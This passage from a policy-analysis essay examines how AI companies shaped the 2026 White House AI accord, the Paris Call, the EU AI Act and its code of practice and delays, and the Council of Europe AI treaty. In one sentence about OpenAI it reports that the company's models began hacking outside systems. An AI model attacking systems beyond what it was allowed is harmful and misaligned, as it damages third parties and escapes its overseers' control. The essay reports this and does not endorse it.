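The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or testing method, Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four points mentions publishing their findings. The text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top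 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In 2023, for instance, several of them promised President Biden that outsiders would test their models before release.

The signatories disagreed about the accord's purpose. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On Sacks's reading, the accord makes a law less necessary, as one would expect from Yew and Judge's argument.

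The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. At its launch, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to the Turkish broadcaster Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The call was open to new signatories, which probably explains why Macron later gave higher totals. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the original Paris text.

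The signatories of the Paris Call ask for a clear and predictable regulatory framework. They commit to a shared way of evaluating advanced models, to accountability, and to sharing information and early warnings. The companies also promised ways to shut their systems down, but outside testing applies only "where appropriate", and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak to be effective, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

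Amodei went further the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines an American law based on five principles, including compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from completely taking over AI development.

| Occasion | What companies asked of governments | What companies committed themselves to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Require evaluators at every leading developer, support limits on pace, negotiate with authoritarian states | Evaluators at Anthropic, then at OpenAI |
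| Security Council | A ban on AI-made biological weapons, common tests, incident reporting | Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" for safety |
| White House accord | Nothing now, perhaps a law later | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Paris Call | A clear and predictable regulatory framework | Shared evaluation, warnings about incidents and means of shutdown |
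| Amodei's November essay | A law with five parts, including speed limits | First steps at Anthropic towards the same principles |

Companies asked governments several times for enforceable rules, but nothing they signed was enforceable. This is partly unavoidable, since a company can't pass a law to bind itself. But it could sign a contract with penalties or give an outside body the power to delay a release, and neither of the two joint texts includes either measure.

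### Telling sincere support from delay

A company that wants no law may still sign a voluntary pledge, because signing demands little and, like lobbying, is worthwhile if it makes an expensive law even slightly less likely. A company that wants a law might sign the same pledge as a first step, so the signature is weak evidence of its motives. Actions that would make no sense for a company trying to prevent a law are better evidence.

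Endorsing a specific bill, with penalties and a starting date, is one such action, especially if the company still supports the bill when it seems likely to pass. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. That is a reasonable position, but a company can hold it indefinitely while Congress does nothing. OpenAI did publish its federal blueprint in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The next test is whether OpenAI backs a bill containing duties it would rather avoid.

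A company's private lobbying should also match its public statements. Letters, meeting records and proposed amendments can show that a company praises regulation in general but objects to each clause, as some did with the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. Political spending is informative too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anthropic have funded opposing sides of the American debate over regulation.

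It is easiest to check whether a company keeps its own promises. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators have begun work, which counts in its favour, though the arrangement's value depends on whether the evaluators can publish criticism without the company's approval. OpenAI's record is less reassuring. Basu recounts that on the day OpenAI's president signed the accord, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

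Amodei's speed limits could be the hardest test, depending on how legislators write them. A limit that slowed every developer equally would protect the leader, so Anthropic could support it for purely commercial reasons while it is ahead. A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would hold back the leader while its rivals caught up. If Anthropic supported that version, neither the bootlegger theory nor a wish to forestall regulation would explain its support well.

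## Does lobbying change the text? The European Union's AI rules

Journalists and campaigners have obtained many letters, meeting records and drafts related to the EU's AI Act. No other set of AI rules offers as much evidence of what lobbying achieved.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each amended the draft, and negotiators from all three bodies then settled the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind used in chatbots.

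Most companies did not try to stop the law altogether. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to a consultation the Commission held in 2020, before it drafted the law. Every type of organisation, including business, supported some mandatory rules. Businesses worried less about harm and wanted laxer rules than campaign groups, unions and research institutes did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Later lobbying was mostly about whom the rules would cover and how strict they would be.

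### OpenAI's paper of 2022

The Commission's first draft classified AI systems by their intended use. A program that ranks job applicants was high-risk because it affects people's careers. A general-purpose model can both rank applicants and write poems. Some legislators wanted to treat all such models as high-risk, which would have required their developers to meet strict rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

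Three OpenAI employees raised the issue with Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent EU officials a seven-page paper. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published the paper after obtaining it through freedom of information requests. OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company made four main requests:

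- Do not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.
- Drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work.
- Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.
- Let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long assessment.

The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 met the first two requests. It also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought this exemption was very close to what OpenAI wanted. By the preference attainment measure, OpenAI got at least three of its four requests.

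But Parliament also created a new category, "foundation models", whose developers would have to prevent the models from generating illegal content, disclose whether they had trained them on copyrighted material, and assess risks. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category. The final Act kept this approach but called the models "general-purpose AI models". All developers of these models have duties on transparency and copyright. If a model may pose a "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and secure it against attack (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*).

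OpenAI's influence looks smaller under process tracing than it does from the score. The request came before the change, and the Commission's record of the June meeting shows that officials understood what the company feared. However, Microsoft and Google also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky use, so legislators might have made the same change without OpenAI's paper. The argument also has some merit, since the maker of a hiring tool knows more about how employers will use it than the developer of the underlying model does. The evidence that the large developers together kept their models out of the high-risk category is fairly good, but the evidence that OpenAI did so alone is much weaker.

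OpenAI also applied blunter pressure in May 2023, when Altman said that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He then withdrew the warning. Parliament still approved its proposed duties for foundation models a few weeks later.

### Three governments and two start-ups

A dispute over the rules for foundation models nearly stopped the Act from passing. In November 2023 France and Germany asked for the rules to be withdrawn, arguing that they would hurt domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said that when he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10% chance of passing.

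Italy joined France and Germany, and the three governments set out their position in a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation", as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported. Developers would follow codes of conduct, and sanctions would come only after systematic breaches and further study. The codes would require companies to publish information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. The law itself would cover AI systems and their uses, but not the foundation models they are built on.

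The three governments could credibly threaten to block the rules. According to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*, they could form a blocking minority in the Council. Strictly, EU rules require a fourth government for that, but the three together had well over the necessary 35% of the EU's population. They also rejected a compromise from Spain, then chair of the Council, that would have set stricter requirements for some models than for others.

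Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks, and it looked much like the Spanish compromise. Most developers got light duties, and the heavier ones applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. At the time, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels.

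| What the three governments wanted | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| Rules for uses of AI, none for the models themselves | Rules for both |
| Codes of conduct in place of binding duties | Binding duties, with a voluntary code to help companies meet them |
| No sanctions at first | Fines, but for general-purpose models only from August 2026 |

The governments therefore gained on the details, although they lost on the main principle. They also removed much of what Parliament had wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that negotiators deleted most of the binding obligations in Parliament's version, including checks on fundamental rights.

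The evidence that companies persuaded governments is quite strong in Germany. Between June and November 2023 the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. In lobbying papers obtained by the German campaign group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should regulate applications but not models. The German government then made the same argument.

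In France, companies lobbied mainly through personal contacts. Mistral had only 22 employees, but its lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former junior minister for digital affairs who had called for more regulation of AI while in office in 2022. Representatives of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next.

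Both governments already wanted to help the companies, though. In April 2023, before the 12 meetings, an internal memo in Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because the press was covering the subject widely. Politicians who wanted a national AI champion also had reason to seek out Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The companies probably supplied the specific argument about models and applications.

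This episode fits poorly with the simplest version of the capture theory, in which the richest firms win. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were tiny compared with Google, and they had influence because two large governments hoped they would grow. But Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. After the companies announced their deal in February 2024, Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the AI Act negotiations had seen the American companies lobby less towards the end, because Mistral was making their case for them. That is a reason for suspicion, but Mistral had its own commercial interest in light rules and would have needed a large cloud supplier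 anyway.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and his counterpart at Aleph Alpha praised "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two start-ups and the big technology companies captured the process. Its evidence shows that they had influence, but capture is harder to support, because the Act kept binding duties on the most powerful models even though three of the EU's largest governments opposed them.

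### Who got into the room for the code of practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models only in broad terms. For example, a developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law, but the Act does not specify what that policy should contain. A code of practice fills in these details. Companies may show that they comply in some other way, but those that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

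The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code and invited comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Participants did not all have the same access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes how the drafting worked, based on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers.

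Companies that develop models had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Nearly half of the companies invited were American, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. About 350 other organisations, including campaign groups, publishers and smaller firms, took part in large online meetings, where they voted on questions sent in beforehand through an app and reacted with emojis. Sources told the investigators that the organisers had promised to share minutes of the company workshops but never did. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third of four drafts, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

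The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could engage "through the same channels". His account is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model developers could attend. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, confirm that the workshops took place. They found this understandable because the companies would have to implement the rules, but noted that campaigners had no equivalent. Uuk is not a fully independent source, because his organisation took part in the drafting and the campaign groups' report quotes him.

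Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. It was right about the numbers, but a developer in a small workshop can explain its objections at length, unlike someone in an online meeting of several hundred people.

The companies' position grew stronger near the end of the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and were the only ones to see the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. They also wrote that some people in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it. This let a company ask for changes in exchange for its signature.

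### What changed between the drafts

The campaign groups compared the second and third drafts with lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. They did not cover the fourth and final draft, which came out later, in July 2025. The best guide to what companies failed to get in that draft is *AI Act* (2025), a statement by CCIA Europe, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google.

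| What companies objected to | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory checks for large-scale illegal discrimination | Google and Microsoft | Optional in the third draft |
| "Due diligence" on the copyright status of other parties' datasets | Google and Microsoft | "Reasonable efforts" to get information in the third draft |
| A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright | Technology companies, as part of their general opposition to the copyright rules | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk in the third draft |
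| Evaluations by outsiders | CCIA Europe | Still in the final code |
| Procedures for handling copyright complaints | CCIA Europe | In the final code |
| Copyright requirements for search engines | CCIA Europe | In the final code |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence that lobbying altered the text. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to move discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one, and the next draft made that change. This is what we would expect if the lobbying had worked, and the shared wording shows that two competitors had coordinated a very specific request.

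The experts who drafted the code could still have had their own reasons for the change. The companies argued that the code was going beyond the Act, and the third draft limited the optional checks to risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". A much weaker model can also discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination is arguably not one of those risks. An expert convinced by this legal argument might have made the same change, although the experts would have heard the argument largely from the companies. Their working notes could show whether the law or the fear of losing signatures influenced them more.

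Not every change that weakened the text followed a documented request. The second draft had already made it optional to check for risks to democracy, the environment and fundamental rights, and the campaign groups do not trace that decision to any lobbying paper.

On copyright, the text moved both toward and away from what industry wanted. CCIA Europe complained that the copyright section had "worsened" in the final code and that the code as a whole still imposed a disproportionate burden. Lobby groups have reasons to complain even after winning, so the complaint alone proves little, but the association named specific new measures. Dawn (2025) reported that the final code also recommends that developers exclude known piracy websites from their training data. Publishers and authors had lobbied too, and they seem to have recovered some of what they had lost after the third draft, though they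 were still dissatisfied.

The American government also wanted a weaker code. In April 2025 the Commission confirmed that the US Mission to the EU had sent it a letter opposing the code. The mission called the code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in carrying out the AI Act, according to a Bloomberg report that Corporate Europe Observatory cites. News of the letter came out after the third draft, so the letter probably doesn't explain the changes in the table. But Vice President JD Vance had attacked European AI rules in Paris in February, and the drafters almost certainly knew that. Preference attainment can't separate the American government's influence from Google's, just as it can't in the invented example where a company and a powerful government both want 20.

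OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code and Google committed to signing, while Meta refused, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Meta had announced its refusal in February, months before the text was final, so its decision can't have depended on the final wording. The other companies' readiness to sign can be explained by how little they would have to change. Caroli and Uuk point out that many of them already followed similar safety commitments, and that an association of the leading developers had acknowledged that the code largely matched the industry's best practices. Experts had told Wei and colleagues the year before that legislators might copy companies' own frameworks, and the code's drafters came close to doing so.

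### The request for a two-year pause

Many European companies outside the AI industry joined the argument in the summer of 2025. On 3 July, 46 chief executives sent the Commission a letter asking for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Their companies included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the chip-equipment maker ASML, as well as the AI developer Mistral. A few days earlier, 33 start-up founders and investors had warned that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in a workable form.

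The Commission replied the same month that there would be no pause in the Act's legal deadlines. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned. But on 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part in May 2026, and the EU published the new law on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

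High-risk systems that stand alone, such as software for screening job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those that form part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, have until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The chief executives had asked for 24 months in each case, so they attained:

Stand-alone systems: 16 ÷ 24 = 67%

Systems in products: 12 ÷ 24 = 50%

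General-purpose models: 0 ÷ 24 = 0%

These scores depend on whose request is used. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper from an association whose members include all the largest technology companies, asked in February 2026 for exactly the dates that became law. Measured against that request, both kinds of high-risk system score 100%. However, DIGITALEUROPE's main demand was to pass the delay quickly as a separate law, to leave time to loosen more of the Act afterwards. Legislators refused and kept the delay together with the other changes.

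Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared the Commission's proposal article by article with lobbying papers and found many close matches. The final law matches the lobbying papers less closely.

| What industry asked for | Who asked | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates for the high-risk duties | DIGITALEUROPE | Granted |
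| Wider permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias | Google and a technology trade association | Granted where strictly necessary, with safeguards |
| AI rules for all regulated products set through the safety laws of each sector | DIGITALEUROPE | Granted for machinery, with a way to limit overlapping duties elsewhere |
| No public registration of systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk | DIGITALEUROPE and another technology trade association | The Commission agreed, but the final law kept a registration duty in changed form |
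| Twelve months' grace for transparency duties, including for companies that only use AI | DIGITALEUROPE | Until 2 December 2026, for developers' duty to mark AI-generated content |
| A higher computing threshold for models with systemic risk | The CCIA | Not in the Commission's proposal |

Legislators also tightened the Commission's proposal in places. The Commission would have given developers until February 2027 to mark AI-generated content, but Parliament and the Council moved the deadline two months earlier. They also added a ban on AI systems that make images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers tools made to produce such images and systems whose developers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Companies were given until 2 December 2026 to comply. Parliament had made a ban on "nudification" apps a key part of its negotiating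 position, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

### Late standards and the change of political mood

The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) officially attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Both reasons can be verified, which matters because governments often give convenient reasons for what they do.

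The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and secure, for example, but does not set out how a manufacturer should prove it. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing harmonised standards that will do so. The standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. According to DIGITALEUROPE, a November 2025 report to the committee showed that only a few standards would be available by mid-2026 and that several would not be ready until late 2026 or 2027. National governments had to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but only a few had finished.

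Companies supply many of the experts who write technical standards, so a company could in principle slow the drafting and then use the missing standard as an argument for postponing the law. But slow drafting doesn't show that anyone did this. DIGITALEUROPE says the standards are late because the subject is new and complex and because serious work could begin only after the Act was adopted. Companies also need the standards, especially small companies that can't afford to work out for themselves what the law requires. The content of the standards is a larger concern than the delay, because a committee that few outsiders follow will decide in detail how strict the high-risk duties are.

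The political mood had also changed before the chief executives wrote their letter. In 2024 a report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, listed the AI Act among the burdens on European competitiveness. That November the EU's leaders called for a "simplification revolution", and the Commission has since proposed ten packages of amendments, on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Lobbying by AI companies can't explain a programme that broad, although business in general had a large influence on it.

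Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. These figures cover all digital policy, including data protection and competition law, so the share spent on AI is unknown. Companies may also have spent more because they saw that the Commission was ready to reopen its laws.

The same study counted 38 meetings between Meta and members of three parliamentary groups on the right and far right since the 2024 election, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the whole previous term. One of those groups still announced that it would abstain, saying the law did too little to simplify the rules, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said that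 the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

Some delay was therefore likely even without the lobbying, because the duties lacked standards and the authorities meant to enforce them did not exist. Lobbying better explains why the delay took the form of fixed dates. The Commission had proposed that the duties could begin earlier if the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. DIGITALEUROPE objected that this left companies unable to plan and asked for the latest dates to become fixed, which Parliament and the Council agreed to do. Legislators may well have wanted certainty for its own sake, but even if the standards are finished early in 2027, the duties for stand-alone systems will not begin until December, and late standards cannot justify that extra wait.

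Late standards do not easily explain the exemption for machinery either, because it is permanent. Makers of industrial machines will follow their own sector's safety law, and the Commission can add AI requirements to it. Industry had pressed for this arrangement across all regulated products, and DIGITALEUROPE credited "sustained industry advocacy" when the Commission proposed it for medical devices in December 2025. Lobbyists have reason to claim such credit, but in this case the request was on record by June 2025, before the Commission's proposal. The main beneficiaries are European manufacturers, which have far more factories and employees in the EU than OpenAI or Google.

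## Why the first AI treaty leaves companies to national choice

While companies lobbied over the AI Act in Brussels, governments were negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty in Strasbourg. Companies took much less interest in the treaty, yet it leaves most of what they do to each government's discretion. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, gives the fullest account of how this happened, drawing on public documents and seven interviews: with a government negotiator, a representative of the European Commission, two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, a campaigner, a company representative and an AI expert. Each side's version therefore depends heavily on one or two people.

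### Which companies the treaty covers

Article 3 of the treaty, as printed in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), requires governments to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

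If a city pays a company for software that decides who gets housing benefit, the treaty's rules on transparency, discrimination and complaints apply. When a bank uses the same software to decide who gets a mortgage, those rules apply only if the country has chosen to extend them to private companies. Otherwise the government must still address the risks, but the Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report on the treaty that "administrative and voluntary measures" can be enough, so an industry pledge might suffice.

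Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the two choices are hard to tell apart, because either way the state has a binding duty to deal with private companies. European human rights law already imposes similar duties. This reading of the law is fair, but a vague duty needs someone to enforce it, and the treaty has no penalties. Governments will report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and settle disputes by negotiation.

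The treaty also leaves out national defence, activities related to national security, and research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption probably covers much of the work of training a new model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the treaty contains no duty aimed at general-purpose AI models. The largest developers therefore had less at stake in the treaty negotiations than in those over the EU's AI Act.

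### How the text changed

The drafts show companies moving out of the treaty's core, and individual rights turning into looser duties for governments.

| Version | Private companies | People dealing with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 and January 2023 | Same scope for public and private actors | A right to know, and a right to human review |
| July 2023 | Any system that could interfere with human rights, with no mention of who runs it | A right to know and, where appropriate, the option of a human |
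| December 2023 | Three competing options | Governments must ensure that people know, with the weaker "seek to ensure" still under discussion |
| Final text, May 2024 | Each government chooses | Governments "seek to ensure" that people know, as appropriate |

Accounts conflict on whether the earliest draft covered the private sector. The civil liberties group Statewatch, which published the draft in January 2023, wrote that it applied only to the public sector (Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Stoyanova quotes a clause covering both public and private actors, citing both early versions, and this quotation is better evidence than Statewatch's summary.

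The scope clause in the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) would have covered a bank's software as well as a city's, although Stoyanova dates the retreat from regulating companies directly to that month. How the treaty would apply to companies was still undecided in December, when the draft published by the Council of Europe (2023) set out three options. Option A kept the July wording. Option B applied the treaty fully to public authorities and required only "appropriate steps" for private companies. Option C covered everyone in principle but let governments deal with companies "progressively". The final text is closest to Option B, with the declaration added.

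Negotiators also removed or weakened other provisions, which drew less attention. The December draft had an article on protecting whistleblowers, which negotiators had not yet agreed on, and another on preserving health. The final treaty has neither. The draft would also have required governments to create mechanisms for banning unacceptable uses of AI, but the treaty only requires them to "assess the need" for a ban. The published documents don't show who asked for these changes.

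### Opt in or opt out

The dispute over private companies was about whether the treaty would cover them by default. The opt-in model would cover them only if a government chose to include them, while the opt-out model would cover them unless a government exempted them.

The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted the treaty to cover private companies only in countries that opted in. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted it to cover them unless a country opted out. The law firm Akin also lists Israel on the American side and reports that all five governments threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies (*International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, 2024). Talks stalled over the dispute in January 2024, and negotiators settled it in March.

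The United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers without votes, according to CADE Project's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. The Council of Europe's members could in principle have adopted a stricter text without them, although Britain, a member, would have objected. Most members did not want to try. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain, Ireland, four other EU states and the European Commission among those who thought wide participation more important than an ambitious text. The EU also had little to lose by giving way, because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required.

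The American negotiators had a legal reason for their position. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so President Biden's administration could direct federal agencies and set terms for their contractors, but had little authority over other companies. Article 3 draws the same line between governments and their contractors on one side and other companies on the other, which suggests that American domestic law shaped the text. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, the negotiators could not deliver coverage of all companies at home.

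But this reason does not explain why the United States rejected opt-out, which would have let it exempt its own companies with a short declaration and no action by Congress. Hoxtell's explanation is that opt-in spared the United States the embarrassment of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. The United States may also have had a commercial reason. American companies sell AI all over the world, and under opt-out the treaty would have covered them in every member country that had not exempted them. No public record shows whether the negotiators considered this.

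The American campaign meets most of the definition of obstruction. The early drafts covered companies, the Commission wanted to keep them in, and several delegations had said in September 2022 that the treaty should include the private sector. Without the American threat not to sign, an opt-out rule, which would have covered companies unless a government chose to exclude them, would probably have had a good chance. The Commission did win one concession, because the treaty does not let governments ignore private companies altogether, which a pure opt-in rule would have allowed.

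### Closed drafting and quiet companies

Campaigners fought hardest over these clauses but were absent when governments drafted them. In January 2023 Statewatch, citing Euractiv, reported that the United States had asked to limit the drafting group to governments so that countries' positions would not become public. The committee made no formal decision on the proposal, but its secretariat, reportedly under American pressure, recorded it in the minutes as a decision.

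Government officials told Hoxtell that closed drafting was faster and let them speak more candidly, because positions had been leaking. The Commission at first wanted an open process but gave way after some EU governments sided with the United States and Britain. The 68 observers from civil society, universities and industry could still attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but they had little time to comment and could not show the drafting group's papers to their own members.

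The closed group also excluded companies, so its secrecy is poor evidence that industry had privileged access. Campaigners outside the group still secured a few changes. Hoxtell credits them with the duty to assess AI's effects on human rights and with wording on the environment in the explanatory report.

Industry participants included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce. They wanted a narrow definition of AI and consistency with the OECD principles and the AI Act, and they opposed restrictive top-down rules. According to Hoxtell, they said little because they saw early on that the treaty would suit them. American companies expected it to impose no direct duties on them, and companies in Europe would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

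Attendance lists support this account. Far fewer company representatives came to plenary meetings after the July 2023 draft, even though that draft did not yet exempt private companies. They may have trusted the American government to win the exemption, or thought that general principles addressed to states posed little threat.

Companies did some lobbying on the treaty. The comments on the first draft that Statewatch leaked include some from corporations, and the International Chamber of Commerce sent written comments in 2023. Companies could also have lobbied ministries in Washington, London or Tokyo, which a study of the Strasbourg meetings would probably miss.

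### The reversal on national security

The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, while the EU argued for less coverage. American officials reasoned that any country could eventually ask to join, and that a government such as China's could not credibly accept limits on its security agencies. They also thought that states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds.

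The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act exempted military uses but not national security as a whole. Member states insisted that the EU's treaties leave security to them, and they widened the exemption. They then refused to give the Commission a mandate to include national security in the Strasbourg treaty.

By December 2023 the draft offered four versions of a security exemption. The narrowest let a government restrict the treaty only where an activity was "necessary to protect essential national security interests". The final version is broader and exempts any activity "related to the protection of" those interests. According to the explanatory report, the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so a company working for an intelligence agency can fall outside the treaty, unlike one working for a housing office. The treaty still covers ordinary police work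 unless national security is at stake.

Three of the four December versions exempted security activities only "if" they complied with international law. The final text replaces this condition with an "understanding" that they comply. Hoxtell counts the reference to human rights law as a win for campaigners, but the December draft already had a stronger version. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) reports that it asked ministers to make compliance with human rights law a condition, but the ministers did not do so.

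### One ratification out of five

The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. At least three of the other four ratifications must come from members of the Council of Europe, since the EU is not a member and its own does not count towards the three. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 states and none of them has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. The treaty would take effect at least three months after the last required ratification. If that came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

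The European Parliament consented to the treaty in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). When the EU ratified it on 15 May, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. This is the stricter of the two choices, but it makes the EU's promise depend on a law that can change. The EU has since delayed the Act's high-risk duties, which postpones much of what it promised to do about companies under the treaty.

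Norway also chose to apply the principles to companies, but Ukraine did not. The other 18 signatories, including the United States, have not declared how they will treat companies and need not do so until they ratify. PACE had unanimously called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged every member state to apply the treaty to them in full.

The EU accepted a weaker text largely to attract the United States and its allies. The United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Hoxtell thinks American ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump.

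### Structural power or state interest

Obstruction by authoritarian governments does very little to explain why the treaty leaves companies to national choice. China took no part, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022. V-Dem classes a few of the remaining members as autocracies, including Azerbaijan and Türkiye, but Hoxtell describes no role for them in either carve-out. A group made up mostly of democracies still chose several features that Ginsburg expects authoritarian governments to prefer, such as flexible duties and settling disputes by negotiation.

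People who emphasise structural power would say the companies were silent because they did not need to argue for an exemption, since governments that depend on their investment had already decided to protect them. Britain's comments of September 2022 fit this explanation well. Officials wrote them while the country was between governments, did not ask for the private sector to be covered, and warned against unnecessary burdens on companies.

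The state interest explanation focuses on what each government could gain. American negotiators avoided promises that Congress might not support, the European Commission wanted other countries to adopt rules like its own, and EU governments protected their control over security. An analysis in the National Law Review similarly concluded that both the United States and the EU had sought limits that served their own interests and had weakened the treaty.

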